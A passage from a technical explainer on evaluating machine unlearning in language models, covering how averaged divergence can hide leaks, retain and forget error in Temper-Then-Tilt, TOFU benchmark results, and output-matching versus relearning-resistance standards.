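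An average can hide a much worse leak. If the unlearned model matches the retrained one perfectly after 9,999 prefixes but gives the secret 90% of the time after one other, the divergence after that prefix is 2.3 nats, but the average over all 10,000 is only 0.00023 nats. If the divergence were equal after every prefix, the same average would allow the model to give the secret at most 0.023% of the time. Reporting the largest divergences, as Georgiev and colleagues do with their 95th percentile, is better than reporting an average, but a 95th percentile would still miss a leak after one prefix in 10,000.

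### Retain error and forget error

The average also depends on which texts it covers. Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *Temper-Then-Tilt*, describe the original model's distribution as a mixture of a retain distribution $r$ and a forget distribution $u$. They measure the unlearned distribution $p$ in two ways:

$$\text{retain error} = \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p), \qquad \text{forget error} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim u}\,\lvert r(x) - p(x)\rvert$$

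The retain error is the forward KL averaged over texts from the retain distribution. It gives almost no weight to texts that are rare in that distribution, even though those texts are where a leak is likely. The forget error averages over the forget distribution instead.

Suppose 1% of what the original model writes is forget material, and none of this material belongs to the retain distribution. A classifier estimates the chance that a text belongs to the retain set, and the method multiplies the text's probability by this estimate. A perfect classifier would give forget material a score of 0. This one gives it 0.095, and correctly gives all other text a score of 1. The share of forget material that remains is

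$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.095}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.095} = 0.00096$$

The retain error is $-\log(1 - 0.00096)$, or 0.00096 nats, whatever the forget material is. The forget error depends on how concentrated that material is. If it is a single memorised phone number, the model still writes that number about once in 1,000 outputs, and the forget error is 0.00096. If it is 1,000 equally likely passages, each appears about once in a million outputs, and the forget error is a thousand times smaller. In either case, someone who collects 1,000 outputs has a 62% chance of finding some forget material, but in the first case it is always the same number.

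Block and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. If the classifier's loss is within $\delta$ of the best possible and forget material makes up a share $\gamma$ of the mixture, the retain error is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, but the forget error can grow in proportion to the highest density of the forget distribution. Their theorems concern continuous data, where a density can be far above 1. If the forget material in the example were spread evenly over an interval of width 0.001, its density would be 1,000 and the forget error 0.96, with the same retain error. The model would leak no more often, but the leaked probability would be concentrated in a smaller space.

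Their remedy is to flatten the original distribution before applying the classifier's scores $c(x)$:

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{orig}}(x)^{1/T}\, c(x), \qquad T \ge 1$$

In the usual example, the original probabilities are (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05), with the secret first. If a classifier scores the secret 0.05 and the others 1, the secret's probability falls to 17% without flattening ($T = 1$) and to 6% with $T = 2$. However, flattening also changes predictions that were already right.

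Both effects appeared when Block and colleagues tested the method on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B. Its average forget quality was 0.91 on the 5% split and 0.67 on the 10% split, while the best competitors scored 0.79 and 0.54. The average probability of correct answers about authors in the retain set fell from 0.99 to about 0.42, though. Block and colleagues consider this drop harmless because the generated answers remained accurate, with a ROUGE-L recall of at least 0.98. But a retrained model would have learned those answers and should be much more confident in them. The method can do very well on a test of the forget set while its output distribution on other data is far from the retrained model's. Like Divergence Decoding without distillation, it leaves the original weights unchanged.

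Researchers can't compute either error exactly for a language model because there are too many possible texts. They instead use statistical tests and membership attacks, which can find differences but can't prove that none remain.

### Matched outputs or removed knowledge

One standard for unlearning, used by Georgiev and colleagues, is that an unlearned model's outputs should be statistically indistinguishable from those of a model retrained without the data. This suits privacy and copyright because if nobody can tell from a model's answers whether it trained on a person's records or an author's book, those answers can't expose the records or reproduce the book any more than a retrained model's could.

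Lee and colleagues focus on dangerous capabilities. Their forget set contains examples of the unwanted skill, which may not come from the original training data. They judge success by how much of the skill an attacker can bring out, including by fine-tuning. Matching outputs offers little protection if someone can download the weights and restore the skill with a short training run.

The formal definition behind the first view is stricter than a comparison of outputs. It requires, for every set $O$ of possible models,

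$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{retrained} \in O] + \delta$$

and the same with the two models exchanged, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small. The set $O$ could contain every model that relearns Korean within a certain number of steps. If the student that started from the original weights almost always belongs to this set and the retrained model almost never does, the student fails the definition, however well its outputs match. Georgiev and colleagues compare only outputs because testing the full definition on a large network is impractical.

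Much of the disagreement is therefore about who has access to the weights. When users can see only the model's answers, matching the outputs may be enough for privacy, as long as the match covers the questions people ask. Once the weights are public, relearning matters for privacy too, because someone who knows part of a person's record could train the model on that part and recover the rest.

A model can also resist relearning without matching a retrained model's outputs. JensUn's model withstood some relearning attacks fairly well, but it refuses questions that a retrained model would try to answer.
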